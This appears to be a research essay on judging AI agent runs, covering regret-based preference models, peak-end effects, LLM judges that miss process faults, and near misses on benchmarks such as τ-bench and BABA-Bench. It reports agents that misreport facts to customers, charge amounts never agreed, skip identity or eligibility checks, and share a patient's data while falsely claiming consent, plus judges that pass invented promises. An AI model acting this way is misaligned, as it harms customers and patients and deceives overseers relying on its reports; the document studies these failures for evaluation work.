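The usual learning method values a clip by the sum of its rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge clips differently. In one example, an agent on a grid loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and another shows two steps away from it. Both add up to −2, so the usual method predicts an even split, but most people would surely prefer the clip where the agent gets closer.

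Another example has two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is about to crash. In the other, it avoids a crash but gets scraped. The scrape loses points and the coming crash is outside the clip, so the sum is higher for the clip in which the car is about to crash.

Knox and colleagues propose that verdicts follow regret, which measures how far the agent fell short of the best decisions available to it. Let V*(s) be the total reward that an agent could still collect from state s if it acted optimally from then on. In an environment without chance, the regret of a clip σ that starts in state s₀ and ends in state s_m is

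regret(σ) = V*(s₀) − [rewards in σ + V*(s_m)]

Suppose both grid clips start five steps from the goal, so V*(s₀) = −5. The good clip moves two steps towards the goal and ends three steps from it, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The bad clip moves two steps away and ends seven steps from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), a follow-up, gives the same value of 4 for the bad clip. If negative regret replaces return in the Bradley–Terry formula, the predicted probability of preferring the good clip is 98%.

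When outcomes depend on chance, the full definition compares each action's expected value with that of the best action, so that luck doesn't affect the assessment. Someone who wins the lottery has a high sum of rewards, but buying the ticket was still a poor decision.

Knox and colleagues also found that the summed-reward model can leave the goal of a task undetermined. In the grid example, adding 2 to the reward of every step means that each step earns 1 instead of losing 1. Any two clips of equal length gain the same amount, so the predicted verdicts stay the same. But an agent that earns a point per step does best by never reaching the goal. Under the regret model, the same change would alter the verdicts, because it changes which actions are best. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons by a judge who follows the regret model identify the set of optimal policies.

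To test the two models on people, the researchers built a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. The van earned 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 if it hit a sheep. It also lost a small number of points with each move, depending on the road surface. Participants learned the rules, with points shown as dollars, and practised driving the van. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

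| Model | Average loss on unseen verdicts | Typical probability given to the actual verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The regret model predicted the preferences better, although neither model fit them closely. Both models led to near-optimal driving when agents were trained on enough of these preferences, and the regret model did so more often with small samples.

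The participants knew the map, the goal and the prices, so they could estimate what would follow a clip. Many judges lack such knowledge, and one who sees two steps from the middle of an unfamiliar agent task has little basis for an estimate. Regret is also measured only from the start of the clip onward, so it covers an identity check skipped earlier only if the starting state shows the omission.

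Comparing whole runs avoids much of this trouble. If two runs start in the same state, continue to the end and involve no chance, nothing lies outside them and the regret model gives the same predictions as summed reward. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) use preferences between whole trajectories partly for this reason. However, they generated their preference labels with the Bradley–Terry formula, so their experiments do not show whether people judge whole runs by adding up the steps.

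### How people rate whole episodes

Psychologists have found that people choosing which of two painful experiences to repeat often do not pick the one with less total pain. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues had 32 male students hold a hand in painfully cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14 °C. The long trial began with the same 60 seconds and continued for another 30, while the water slowly warmed to 15 °C, which most participants still found unpleasant. The researchers varied which trial came first. When asked which trial they would repeat, 22 of the 32 students chose the long one, although the short one would have meant less pain. In a replication, 24 of 37 people made the same choice.

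The better ending seems to explain this. Of the 21 students whose reported discomfort fell by at least two points on a 14-point scale during the last 30 seconds, 17 chose the long trial. Of the other 11, five chose the long trial and six chose the short one.

Kahneman and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment that put people in a position closer to a preference judge's. Participants read a series of discomfort ratings, supposedly from someone else, given every five minutes during an unpleasant experience. They rated the series 2-5-8-4 as much less unpleasant than 2-5-8, although it is the same series with five more minutes of discomfort. A combination of the worst and final ratings accounted for 94% of the variation in their judgments, and duration added only 3%, so they apparently used two points from the record even though they had all of it in front of them, in order.

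Medical studies found the same pattern. In a 1996 study, Redelmeier and Kahneman recorded pain in real time from 154 patients during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, and 133 during lithotripsy, which breaks up kidney stones with shock waves. They later asked the patients how much total pain they had felt. Armitage (2025) recounts in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* that the answers correlated strongly with the worst pain and with the pain in the last three minutes, and that patients did not remember long procedures as especially unpleasant. In an earlier report on colonoscopy that Kahneman and colleagues cite, procedures lasted from 4 to 69 minutes and duration had no significant effect. The doctors and nurses who watched those patients also judged by the worst and final moments.

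The pattern has limits. *Mental effort and discomfort* reports that people's average discomfort during a demanding mental task predicted their later ratings, as did the peak and the end, but total discomfort did not. For ordinary days, the end may hardly matter. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites a study of three national samples in which the duration-weighted average of people's feelings best predicted how they rated the day. The same paper describes evidence that the influence of peaks and ends weakens over weeks. A log of an agent's work probably resembles a demanding task or an ordinary day more than holding a hand in cold water, so its judges may not show the effect at full strength.

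### Values to respect or errors to remove

Kahneman and colleagues regard the choice of the long trial as a mistake. They doubt that anyone offered a towel after 60 seconds would have chosen to keep a hand in the water. Most participants knew which trial had lasted longer but did not use that knowledge. One muttered that the choice "doesn't seem to make much sense".

However, memories have consequences. In *Memories of colonoscopy* (2003), Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman randomly assigned half of 682 patients to a slightly longer procedure, in which the instrument stayed still briefly at the end. Armitage reports that those patients remembered the procedure as less unpleasant and were more likely to return for another, which can benefit their health. But Armitage argues that doctors who do this without telling patients fail to respect their autonomy, and that telling them might weaken the effect.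 A better memory may be worth something, but it doesn't show that the longer procedure hurt less.

Giving extra weight to the worst moment of an agent's run is often reasonable, since one deleted database can outweigh fifty useful steps. The end also deserves weight when the user has to live with the final state. But if a judge prefers a run with an additional harmful step to the same run without it, just because the extra step was milder than the one before, that preference is hard to defend as a value. A developer can test for it by showing judges such pairs, and could also tell them about the difference afterwards and ask whether they stand by their verdict.

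A tally that sorts errors by severity preserves the worst moment, which is the same in any order, but no tally shows which event came last. Neither moment is a sum over steps, so a reward model that adds up step scores can only approximate the preferences of a judge who cares about them.

### Judges that see the order and miss it

A judge that is given events in order may not use their order. In *Order Matters*, Ianaro, Gabbrielli and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models, which read both images and text, as judges of picture sequences of cooking recipes. Each model received a written description of the steps and two sequences, one correct and one altered, and had to pick the better one. Some altered sequences contained a picture from another recipe, and others had the right pictures in the wrong order.

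The main tests used two models with about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. After further training on the task, one of them detected foreign pictures with 75% to 82% accuracy but wrong orders with only 59% to 62%, where guessing would give about 50%. Ianaro and colleagues attribute the weakness to the models' architecture and argue that making the models larger does not remove it.

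Their own results with larger models support only part of that. Gemma-4-31B, a Google model with 31 billion parameters, reached 91% on the recipe pairs overall, but it gave no usable answer in 38.6% of cases. If the 91% covers only usable answers, it got about 56% of all comparisons right. On swaps of neighbouring pictures, its accuracy fell from 92% for the first two pictures to 58% for the last two. For the small models, late swaps had been slightly easier to detect, which makes a single architectural cause less convincing. Another model, Qwen3.6-27B, scored between 49% and 83% depending on how the prompt arranged the text and pictures.

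A judge who gets sampled screenshots of an agent's run faces a task similar to putting recipe pictures in order, though the two are not the same and stronger models may do much better. For a rule that is known in advance, a line of text such as "refund before checks: 1" may be safer than screenshots from which the judge has to work out the order.

### Violations that only a total reveals

Adding up an agent's steps sometimes reveals a violation that a judge of individual steps would miss. Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, describe cases in which every step passes its own check but the run as a whole breaks a rule. In one, a purchasing agent may spend up to $100 at a time without approval and up to $250 a day. It makes three purchases of $90 in one day, each within the single-purchase limit, but the total is $270. A more accurate check of individual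 purchases would not help, because no single purchase breaks a rule.

The order of the purchases doesn't matter here, and a tally is better than a clip that shows one of them. But the tally has to be in dollars, because "three purchases" would also describe three $80 purchases, which come to $240 and are allowed.

The timing of a count also matters. In another of their cases, an insurer's rule sends any application with three or more material exceptions to a senior reviewer. The software finds four in one application. One component then establishes that two addresses are the same property, another removes a loss as a duplicate, and a third decides that a discrepancy in floor area is too small to matter. Each acts within its authority, and the final count is one, so no senior reviewer sees the application. A judge given only the final count would find nothing wrong, but the original count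 would show that the rule might have applied.

In another case, an insurer requires a manager's review when a customer's losses over five years exceed $250,000. The agent reads a record of $210,000 in losses, checks it against the limit, and correctly lets the application through. Another document then adds a claim of $75,000, and the agent issues a quote without repeating the check. The total of $285,000 shows that a manager should have reviewed the application. A judge also needs to know when the second document arrived to see that the check worked properly but ran too early.

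## How a result was reached

An agent can take the right steps in the right order and still reach its result badly. Suppose the refund agent follows V C R A, but the eligibility check is negative and the agent pays anyway. Or suppose the check is positive, but the agent then tells the customer that the money will arrive tomorrow, which nothing in the record supports. In both cases, the list of steps is the same as for a faultless run.

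### Process, order and efficiency

The process behind a result includes the agent's actions, its grounds for each, and the truth of what it told people. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) divides this into four comparisons, which check the agent's actions against the rules, its statements about the rules against the rules themselves, the facts it reports against what its tools returned, and its claims about its own actions against what it did. An ordered list of tool calls helps mainly with the first comparison, and is often not enough even for that.

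An agent that looks up the same order three times is inefficient but breaks no rule. Some measures mix inefficiency with rule-breaking. *AgentLens* classed 10.7% of passing runs by coding agents as "Lucky Passes", but its score rewards low waste as well as a coherent approach, so the figure doesn't show how often agents broke rules.

Breaking rules does not necessarily save effort either. In *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026), agents arranged care for simulated patients in cases adapted from real ones. Successful runs took 80 steps if they broke a rule and 56 if they did not. Harder cases probably explain part of that gap, but when the same model handled the same case, the run that broke a rule was still six steps longer on average.

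### Good results by bad routes

Cao and colleagues used τ-bench, in which simulated customers ask an agent to change flights or return goods. The benchmark decides whether a run succeeded largely from the final state of the database. Three models attempted each task four times. GPT-5 then read the full conversations, together with the company's rules and the expected solution, and marked violations. Cao and colleagues kept a success only if it passed all four comparisons and the agent had also respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions. They call the rest corrupt successes.

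| Agent | Domain | Success rate | Success rate without violations | Corrupt share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

In retail, Mistral-Large-3 beats Kimi-K2-Thinking on success alone but loses to it when rule violations are counted. A judge who saw only final states would therefore rank the two agents in the wrong order for a shop that wants its rules followed.

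Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, found an even higher share with a tool called AgentPex. AgentPex uses one set of LLM calls to extract rules from the agent's instructions and another to check a run against them. They applied it to τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Of 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a perfect score, 48 (83%) contained at least one violation.

Models supplied most of the labels behind both figures. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that GPT-5 had marked as corrupt successes and confirmed about 95% of them. This is good evidence that the flagged cases were mostly real, but little evidence about how many violations GPT-5 missed. GPT-5 was also one of the three agents tested, and it had the best results. Checking only the flagged cases cannot rule out that it judged its own runs leniently. For AgentPex, people checked 13 flagged runs and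 found no false alarms, but all 13 came from one domain, and none came from the checker that detects the most common violation.

BABA-Bench avoids most of this difficulty. Each time the agent acts, a program checks whether the agent had the necessary permission and evidence. Vasudevan and colleagues ran 14 recent models on 47 cases, three times each. Of the 921 runs that reached every required outcome, 254 (28%) broke a rule. The share rose from 11% in the easiest cases to 45% in the hardest. An LLM still translates the agent's requests into operations the program can check, and the accuracy of its translations on these runs is unknown.

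Other work finds far fewer violations. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) reports that in airline tasks from τ²-bench, 1 of 152 successful runs in one set and 10 of 189 in another broke a rule the researchers had written as code. The database check already catches many forbidden changes, because they leave the database in the wrong state. But the same paper cites runs by another model in which 17 of 98 successes broke a coded rule. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that includes banking tasks, 71 of 570 successes did.

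The rate thus depends on the agent, what the success test already covers and which rules count. Many of the violations Cao and colleagues found were false statements, which leave no trace in a database.

### Serious violations and formalities

In one airline case, a passenger asked Mistral-Large-3 to upgrade a ticket. The agent quoted a price difference of $69 without looking up the fare, the passenger agreed, and the agent charged $209. A correct run would have made the same upgrade and the same charge, so the final database was correct. The only fault was that the passenger had not agreed to pay $209.

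Kimi-K2-Thinking told another passenger that a flight leaving at 11 p.m. left at 5 p.m. When a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member, GPT-5 looked up the account, which showed regular membership, but then passed the case to a human colleague with a note that described the customer as a Gold member. In both cases the agent had the correct fact in its context, and the database again showed no sign of a problem.

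Other violations are less serious, such as an unnecessary transfer to a human colleague. Some are not the agent's fault. In several conversations, the simulated customer confirmed a request and ended the session in the same message, so the agent could not carry it out.

Most of the 723 violations that the AgentPex study found in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's runs were formalities. In 449 of them, the model wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbid. AgentPex also penalised the model for telling a customer that her itinerary "now makes more sense", because the rules prohibit subjective comments. If neither kind of violation counted, the 83% would probably be much lower.

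OpenAI's o4-mini never mixed text and tool calls in this way, and it scored best of the three models on following the required workflow. But it was the only one to change accounts without verifying the customer's identity, which it did seven times. A tally of violations would rank it above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although most shops would surely worry more about seven unverified account changes than about several hundred badly formatted messages.

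### A test with known faults

Finding out what a judge misses is easier when the faulty runs are known in advance. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk much like the invented refund shop. A fixed script handles every request correctly. It verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy for the item and checks eligibility. It then pays the authorised amount or hands the case to an employee, and replies.

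A second program takes a correct run, changes one thing and runs the altered version again, so the tool results are genuine. The payment tool pays whether or not the agent has checked eligibility, as a real one might. This produced 400 runs. Of these, 100 were clean and 300 had one fault each, with 50 runs for each of six fault types. Four of the six types leave the final reply unchanged.

The main judge was Qwen2.5 14B, a small open model, used in two set-ups. The reply-only judge got the customer's request and the agent's final reply, and had to decide whether the reply resolved the request correctly and completely. Its prompt warned that not being shown the agent's steps was no evidence of a fault. The step judge got every thought, tool call and result as well as the reply, and had to check each step against the desk's written procedure.

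Mohammadi compares the judges by recall, the share of faulty runs that a judge flags, and by a second measure called paired discrimination:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of the same runs flagged without the fault

The second measure compares how often a judge flags faulty runs with how often it flags the clean runs they came from. It is 1 if the judge flags every faulty run and none of the clean originals, and 0 if it flags both equally often. The main test applies this measure to the 251 faulty runs whose clean originals the judges had also read.

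| Fault | Reply-only judge: recall | Reply-only judge: paired discrimination | Step judge: recall | Step judge: paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the refund policy | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| Requests the policy for an invented product code | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| Pays without the eligibility check | 74% | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| Pays an unauthorised amount | 76% | 0 | 100% | 1 |
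| Stops early and sends a holding message | 100% | 0.66 | 96% | 0.96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | 50% | 0.16 | 18% | 0.18 |

The reply-only judge also flagged 33 of the 100 clean runs, while the step judge flagged none.

### Why recall misleads

For the first four types, the reply-only judge reads the same text with and without the fault. This is the earlier case φ(τ₁) = φ(τ₂), so in theory paired discrimination should be zero for any model. In the main test, the two verdicts were identical in each of the 151 such pairs, including the stated confidence and the written reasons.

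The judge still seems to catch three quarters of the unauthorised payments because it often flags replies that announce a refund. It flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds, but none of the 50 clean runs in which the agent handed over a case because the refund window had closed, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. The two payment faults can occur only when a refund is due, so they always occur on requests that the judge tends to flag anyway.

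When Mohammadi repeated the test two months later with a newer version of the software that runs the model, recall on these four types fell from 34–76% to 20–26%, but paired discrimination stayed at zero. A developer who tracked only recall might have concluded that the judge had become much worse at detecting these faults, although it had never been able to detect them.

Sorting the faults by their consequences does not solve the problem. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of the faults that led to a wrong refund or a missing decision, and 45% of those that did not change the outcome. Subtracting its flags on the clean originals leaves 39% and 5%. More than half of its flags on the outcome-changing faults were on runs whose reply had not changed.

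A still smaller judge, Llama 3.1 8B, received all the steps and flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one. Its recall was 99% and its paired discrimination was about zero. A reviewer that objects to every answer catches every fault but is useless, so *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) uses a similar measure to test whether reviewers notice clauses that are no longer in force.

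### What the judge sees and what it is asked

The two main judges differed in both their instructions and their input, so the table alone does not show which difference mattered. Mohammadi therefore published predictions and then tested every combination of the two. The figures below are paired discrimination on the 200 faults that leave the reply unchanged.

| | Asked to judge the reply | Asked to check each step |
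|---|---|---|
| Sees only the request and reply | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Sees every step | 0.69 | 1.00 |

Asking the judge to check each step has no effect if it isn't shown the steps. The tiny negative value comes from one pair, where the model gave different answers to the same text. But the instruction matters once the steps are visible. When the judge was shown everything and told to report a fault only if the reply itself gave a reason, it still flagged all 100 unauthorised or unchecked payments, contrary to a literal reading of its instructions. It flagged only 32 of the 50 requests for an invented product and 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent never read the policy.

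This judge noticed problems with money even when nobody asked how the result was reached, but mostly ignored a skipped document. A developer who cares about the skipped document has to ask the judge about it.

### Invented promises

The step judge flagged only 9 of 50 runs with the last fault type, in which the agent follows the procedure and then adds a false sentence to its reply. The step judge and the reply-only judge have practically the same paired scores, 0.16 and 0.18. The reply-only judge's recall is nearly three times as high, but it flagged the unaltered replies almost as often as the altered ones.

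Even the 0.18 overstates how well the step judge caught the faults. The faults used four invented sentences, and the judge flagged the one about a €10 voucher all eight times it appeared. It flagged the other three in only one of 42 runs. In one run, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the record. The judge checked all six steps, found that each followed the procedure, and passed the run with a stated confidence of 92%.

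The judge's prompt included the desk's procedure, which allows the reply to assert only what the observations support. The judge also had all the evidence it needed, so a fuller view would not have helped. In 39 of its 41 misses, the judge mentioned the reply in its reasons, and in 11 it mentioned the invented content and accepted it. One plausible explanation is that the judge ticked off the reply as the last item on a checklist because the agent had sent one. To verify a promise, it would have had to search the earlier steps and notice that nothing supported it. The experiment does not establish this explanation, and a model's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its verdict.

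### How far the results carry

The zero for unchanged replies holds for any judge given only the request and the reply. The step judge's perfect score on four fault types is a much narrower result because it comes from one small model in one simulated shop. The step judge was tested on 100 clean runs, so its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of an agent's runs were faulty, up to 45% of the judge's flags could then be false alarms.

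Planted faults also differ from real ones. In runs altered to overpay, the reply still named the authorised amount. When Mohammadi let Qwen2.5 14B act as the agent for 60 requests, all 20 replies about refunds named the amount actually paid, so a judge that saw only the reply would have a chance to notice an overpayment. A rule checker found 13 faulty runs among the 60, all of them early stops. The step judge flagged only six of these, although it had caught 44 of 50 planted early stops in the same round of tests. The real agent often stopped with a reply that read like a resolution, while the planted reply stated that the agent was still looking into the matter.

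*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) is a later study that reaches similar conclusions in a different field and with more models. Ghafouri planted 416 faults in runs of agents that work with patient records, and tested six open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters as judges. When the judges saw only the task and the final answer, they flagged 56% of clean runs, and their paired discrimination was −0.01 on faults that left the answer unchanged. Discrimination rose to 0.49 when they also saw the agent's tool calls, and to 0.80 when they saw the records those calls returned and the agent's reasoning as well. The second gain came from the records, since judges that saw them without the reasoning did just as well. The records contain the grounds for the agent's actions, which a list of calls leaves out.

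Here too, false statements were the hardest faults to judge. Judges that saw the full run reached a paired discrimination of only 0.45 when the agent reported a value that contradicted the patient's record. Ghafouri read the reasons behind 40 verdicts of "safe" and found nine in which the judge acknowledged the contradiction but passed the run anyway.

### If only results matter

Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes added up prices itself instead of using the calculator its instructions required. Sharma and colleagues note that this can look like an advantage rather than a fault if the sum is right. Some people will object more generally that a shop has rules to get good results, so an agent that gets a good result without following them has done nothing wrong.

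The objection is weakest where a rule protects someone whose interests do not show up in the result. The identity check in the refund shop protects the account holder, who may not be in the conversation. If an impostor gets the refund, the summary still reads "refund paid, customer answered".

In BABA-Bench, agents most often broke rules about the patient's consent. One patient allowed Claude Opus 5 to contact a primary care office about a mobility scooter. The agent then booked an appointment with a separate wheelchair clinic, gave it the patient's date of birth and insurance number, and said that the patient had signed a consent for this. The patient got the appointment but lost control over who received the information.

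Someone who cares only about results can reasonably reply that privacy is part of the result. But if the result includes everything that happened to everyone affected, the final screen does not show it, and the judge has to look at the messages the agent sent.

The answer is different for rules that guard against future cases. Suppose 95% of customers who ask for a refund are eligible, a correct refund scores 1, a wrong one scores −10, and each eligibility check subtracts 0.05. An agent that always checks, and refuses customers who aren't eligible, averages 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 = 0.90 per request. An agent that never checks averages 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45. But on 95% of requests, the agent that never checks scores 0.05 higher because it skips the check. A judge who compares single results would therefore usually prefer that agent, even though its average score is half as high.

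A shop with accurate results from thousands of requests could discover this without looking at the process. The objection is therefore sound for large samples in which someone measures every loss. But preference judges usually compare two runs at a time, and a skipped check is often their only sign of what the agent will do when a customer isn't eligible. Ghafouri found nine natural examples among 587 runs that a medical benchmark had accepted. In each, the agent was right not to order a treatment or test, but it had not looked up the laboratory result that would justify the decision.

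The objection succeeds where a rule serves no purpose. If it makes no difference whether the agent writes to the customer and calls a tool in the same message, a judge loses nothing by ignoring this and may prefer a worse run by penalising it. Cao and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their measure, which disqualifies a run for any violation, regardless of severity. They suggest weighting violations by risk.

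Developers can't always tell from a rule alone whether it has a purpose. The ban on mixing text and tool calls could stop an agent from announcing a cancellation before the tool has confirmed it, even though the ban looks like a formality. The calculator rule may be pointless for a model that never gets simple sums wrong, but Mistral-Large-3 told one airline customer that the total was $282 when the tool results implied $542. A developer needs records of an agent's arithmetic to know whether the calculator rule is a safeguard for that agent or just a formality.

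## Near misses

If an agent skips an eligibility check and the customer is eligible, the shop loses nothing. The run is still a near miss, meaning harm or a rule violation was possible and only luck or a late catch prevented it. Near misses are hard to summarise because the problem is something that did not happen.

### Telling near misses from safe runs

All five runs in this table end with the right refund in the right account and a polite reply, so they look the same to a judge who sees only the final screen.

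| Type of run | What the agent does | Why the shop loses nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky escape | Sends a $90 refund twice | The payment service happens to fail on the second attempt |
| Skipped check | Pays $90 without checking eligibility | The customer happens to be eligible |
| Late catch | Submits a refund of $900 instead of $90 | An employee notices and corrects the amount |
| Safe success | Does both checks and pays $90 | The checks ruled out a wrong payment |
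| Deliberate recovery | Types $900, compares it with the order before submitting, and corrects it | The agent's own procedure found the error |

To tell these apart, we can imagine repeating the run many times. The agent knows and does the same things up to the risky step, while everything it couldn't know, such as whether the customer is eligible, varies as it does in practice. Let p be the share of repetitions that end in harm and L the average cost of that harm. The share p is close to zero for a safe success, and also for a deliberate recovery if the agent compares the amounts every time. It can be large for a skipped check or a lucky escape, even though this run ended well.

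If the employee notices 99% of wrong amounts, a late catch shows the approval step working as a safeguard, though the agent deserves no credit for it. If they notice only half, the shop was lucky. Almost any run could end badly in some circumstances, so a judge needs a threshold for calling one a near miss. That threshold is better based on the expected loss pL than on p alone, because a 1% chance of wiping the order database matters much more than a 1% chance of losing $5.

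If the rules require the check, a run that skips it and still gets the right result is also a corrupt success. But many corrupt successes aren't near misses, because breaking the rule put nobody at risk. Luck can also stop an agent that attempts harm, but in that case what the agent intended matters more than how likely the harm was.

### A fact about what could have happened

Whether a run was a near miss depends on more than the run itself, so even the full record can leave out something the judge needs. The earlier definition of loss ruled this out because it treated a run's value as a function of the run alone. Suppose two shops have the same record, V R A, for an eligible customer. The first shop's payment tool refuses ineligible customers, while the second shop's pays anyone. Only the second shop had a near miss, but a judge who has the complete record and doesn't know how the payment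 tool works can't tell which shop the record came from.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* formalises objectives about what is possible by defining a modal reward, R◇(s, a, T). This reward depends on the transition function T, which gives the probability of each next state after each action, as well as on the state s and the action a. The paper's example is the instruction "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". The agent doesn't have to return, but it must never enter a state with no way back, and T determines which states those are. A coding agent breaks an instruction of this kind if it deletes the only backup of a database and then upgrades the database without errors, even though nobody loses any data.

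The paper proves that, for any one transition function T, some ordinary reward ranks all policies exactly as the modal reward does. But no single ordinary reward does so for every T, unless the modal reward's dependence on T makes no real difference. A designer can penalise payments made without a check in the shop whose tool pays anyone, but the same penalty punishes a harmless step in the shop whose tool refuses ineligible customers. The designer therefore has to know how the tool works to choose the right penalty. To write an ordinary reward for the instruction about returning, someone would have to list every state from which the agent can get back to the start, which is laborious and defeats much of the purpose of letting an agent learn in an unfamiliar environment.

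The theorem is about reward functions, but judges depend on T in the same way. A full record contains one path through the environment, with one result for each action. To learn what else could have happened, a judge needs other sources, such as tool documentation, customer statistics, or a test system in which someone repeats the payment with an ineligible customer. Even with all of these, the judge still needs to see the risky step, which a summary may omit.

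### The expected cost of a skipped check

Suppose 5% of the customers who ask for a refund are ineligible, and a wrong refund costs the shop $200. An agent that never checks eligibility loses the shop an average of 0.05 × $200 = $10 per run. But the chance that 20 runs include no wrong refunds is 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

Results alone are therefore weak evidence about the agent. Suppose a judge sees only the losses and initially thinks the agent is equally likely to always check or never check. After 20 runs without a loss, the judge should still put the probability that the agent never checks at 0.36 / (1 + 0.36) ≈ 26%.

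Measuring the expected loss from results takes longer still. The loss per run has a standard deviation of $200 × √(0.05 × 0.95) ≈ $44, so the average over 20 runs has a standard error of almost $10, about as large as the expected loss itself. Reducing the standard error to $2 takes about 475 runs. A judge who sees one skipped check, and knows that skipping it carries a 5% chance of losing $200, can calculate the expected loss of $10 from a single run.

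The accuracy of that estimate depends on the judge's knowledge. If only 2% of customers are ineligible, the true expected loss is $4, and the judge's estimate is more than twice that.

### Finding skipped checks in finished runs

In *Near-Miss* (March 2026), Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues search automatically for skipped checks, using the airline tasks from a corrected version of τ²-bench. In one task, a customer asks to cancel a reservation made that morning. The airline allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. In several runs, the agent took the customer's word for the booking date and cancelled without looking it up. The customer was telling the truth, so the final database was correct.

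The method has four steps:

1. An LLM turns the airline's written policy into guard code, a short program for each tool that changes the database. The guard for cancellations looks up the reservation and tests whether the customer booked less than 24 hours ago.
2. For every change in a finished run, the method executes the matching guard with the details the agent used, such as the reservation number.
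3. Whenever the guard needs to read something from the database, the method searches the earlier part of the run for the same reading, or for another that gives the same information. A list of all the customer's reservations would do as well as the details of this one.
4. If the search finds nothing, the agent made the change without information that the policy requires. If the final database is nevertheless correct, the run counts as a near miss.

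The guard supplies some of what the record lacks by listing facts that could have made the change wrong. It doesn't include how likely those facts are or how much harm a wrong change would do, so a skipped date check counts the same whether half of all customers lie about the date or one in a thousand does.

Six models attempted 50 tasks four times each. Rabinovich and colleagues report near misses in 8% to 17% of the runs in which the agent changed the database. The last column of the table shows the same near misses divided by the number of successful runs.

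| Agent | Failed runs | Near misses per run with a database change | Near misses per successful run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 chat | 48% | 17% | 16% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27% | 14% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 23% | 14% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41% | 12% | 12% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 40% | 9% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61% | 8% | 16% |

The choice of denominator changes the ranking. Qwen2.5-72B has the lowest published rate, but it changed the database in 144 runs and succeeded in only about 78. A failed run can't be a near miss by this definition, so an agent that fails often looks more careful. Rabinovich and colleagues advise caution about this model's figure. The last column is also imperfect because it includes successes in which the agent rightly changed nothing.

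The rate also depends on the search in step 3. One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand and found near misses in 7% of them. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched every label. Code written by GPT-5.1-Codex also found every near miss, but most of the runs it flagged were not near misses, and using it would have given rates of 17% for one agent and 20% for the other. The researchers chose the Claude code because it performed best of four search methods on these runs, so it may be a little less accurate elsewhere.

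The most common omission was moving a passenger to a new flight without confirming that the flight was open for booking. The researchers had added two tools to the benchmark so that agents could make such checks, including one for looking up a flight's status. Some agents also charged or refunded the payment method on the original reservation without checking whether it was still valid.

An agent passes this test if it reads the reservation, even if it then ignores the date. The method also doesn't cover problems caught late, or rules about what an agent tells customers. The agents with the most outright policy violations weren't clearly the ones with the most near misses, so a developer can't estimate one rate from the other.

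### Counting changes instead of runs

*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, August 2026) applies a similar measure to a system that tells an agent which step of a procedure comes next. Among successful runs in which a change was the right result, it reports the share of individual database changes that lacked at least one reading required by the guard. For a GPT-5.4 agent, that share fell from 25.4% to 15.6% in airline tasks and from 47.6% to 34.7% in retail with the guidance system.

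These rates are higher than those of Rabinovich and colleagues partly because they exclude failed runs and can count one omitted reading against several changes in the same run. The difference is therefore not evidence that agents became more careless between March and August.

In telecom tasks, the measure gave 0% for every system. Kang and colleagues warn that this means little, because the guards check for database reads, while much of a telecom agent's work is asking customers questions and guiding them through steps on their own phones in the right order. When two of the researchers separately wrote out the required procedure, they found that the unguided agent had followed all of it in only 28 of its 79 successful telecom runs.

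### Errors that another agent catches

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (*EAIR*, October 2026) collected data on errors that are caught late by simulating companies in which several LLM agents divide the work. They recorded separately whether a step went wrong, whether a failure resulted, whether a later step stopped it, and whether it reached the final decision or someone outside the company.

In one workflow, a finance manager is personally inclined to support an 18% discount, but the pricing committee hasn't approved it. This information passes through a summary, the customer database and a sales forecast before reaching an email for the customer. Across 150 runs with ten models, incorrect information appeared in a handoff in 96 runs, and the workflow stopped it before it reached the customer in 60 of those.

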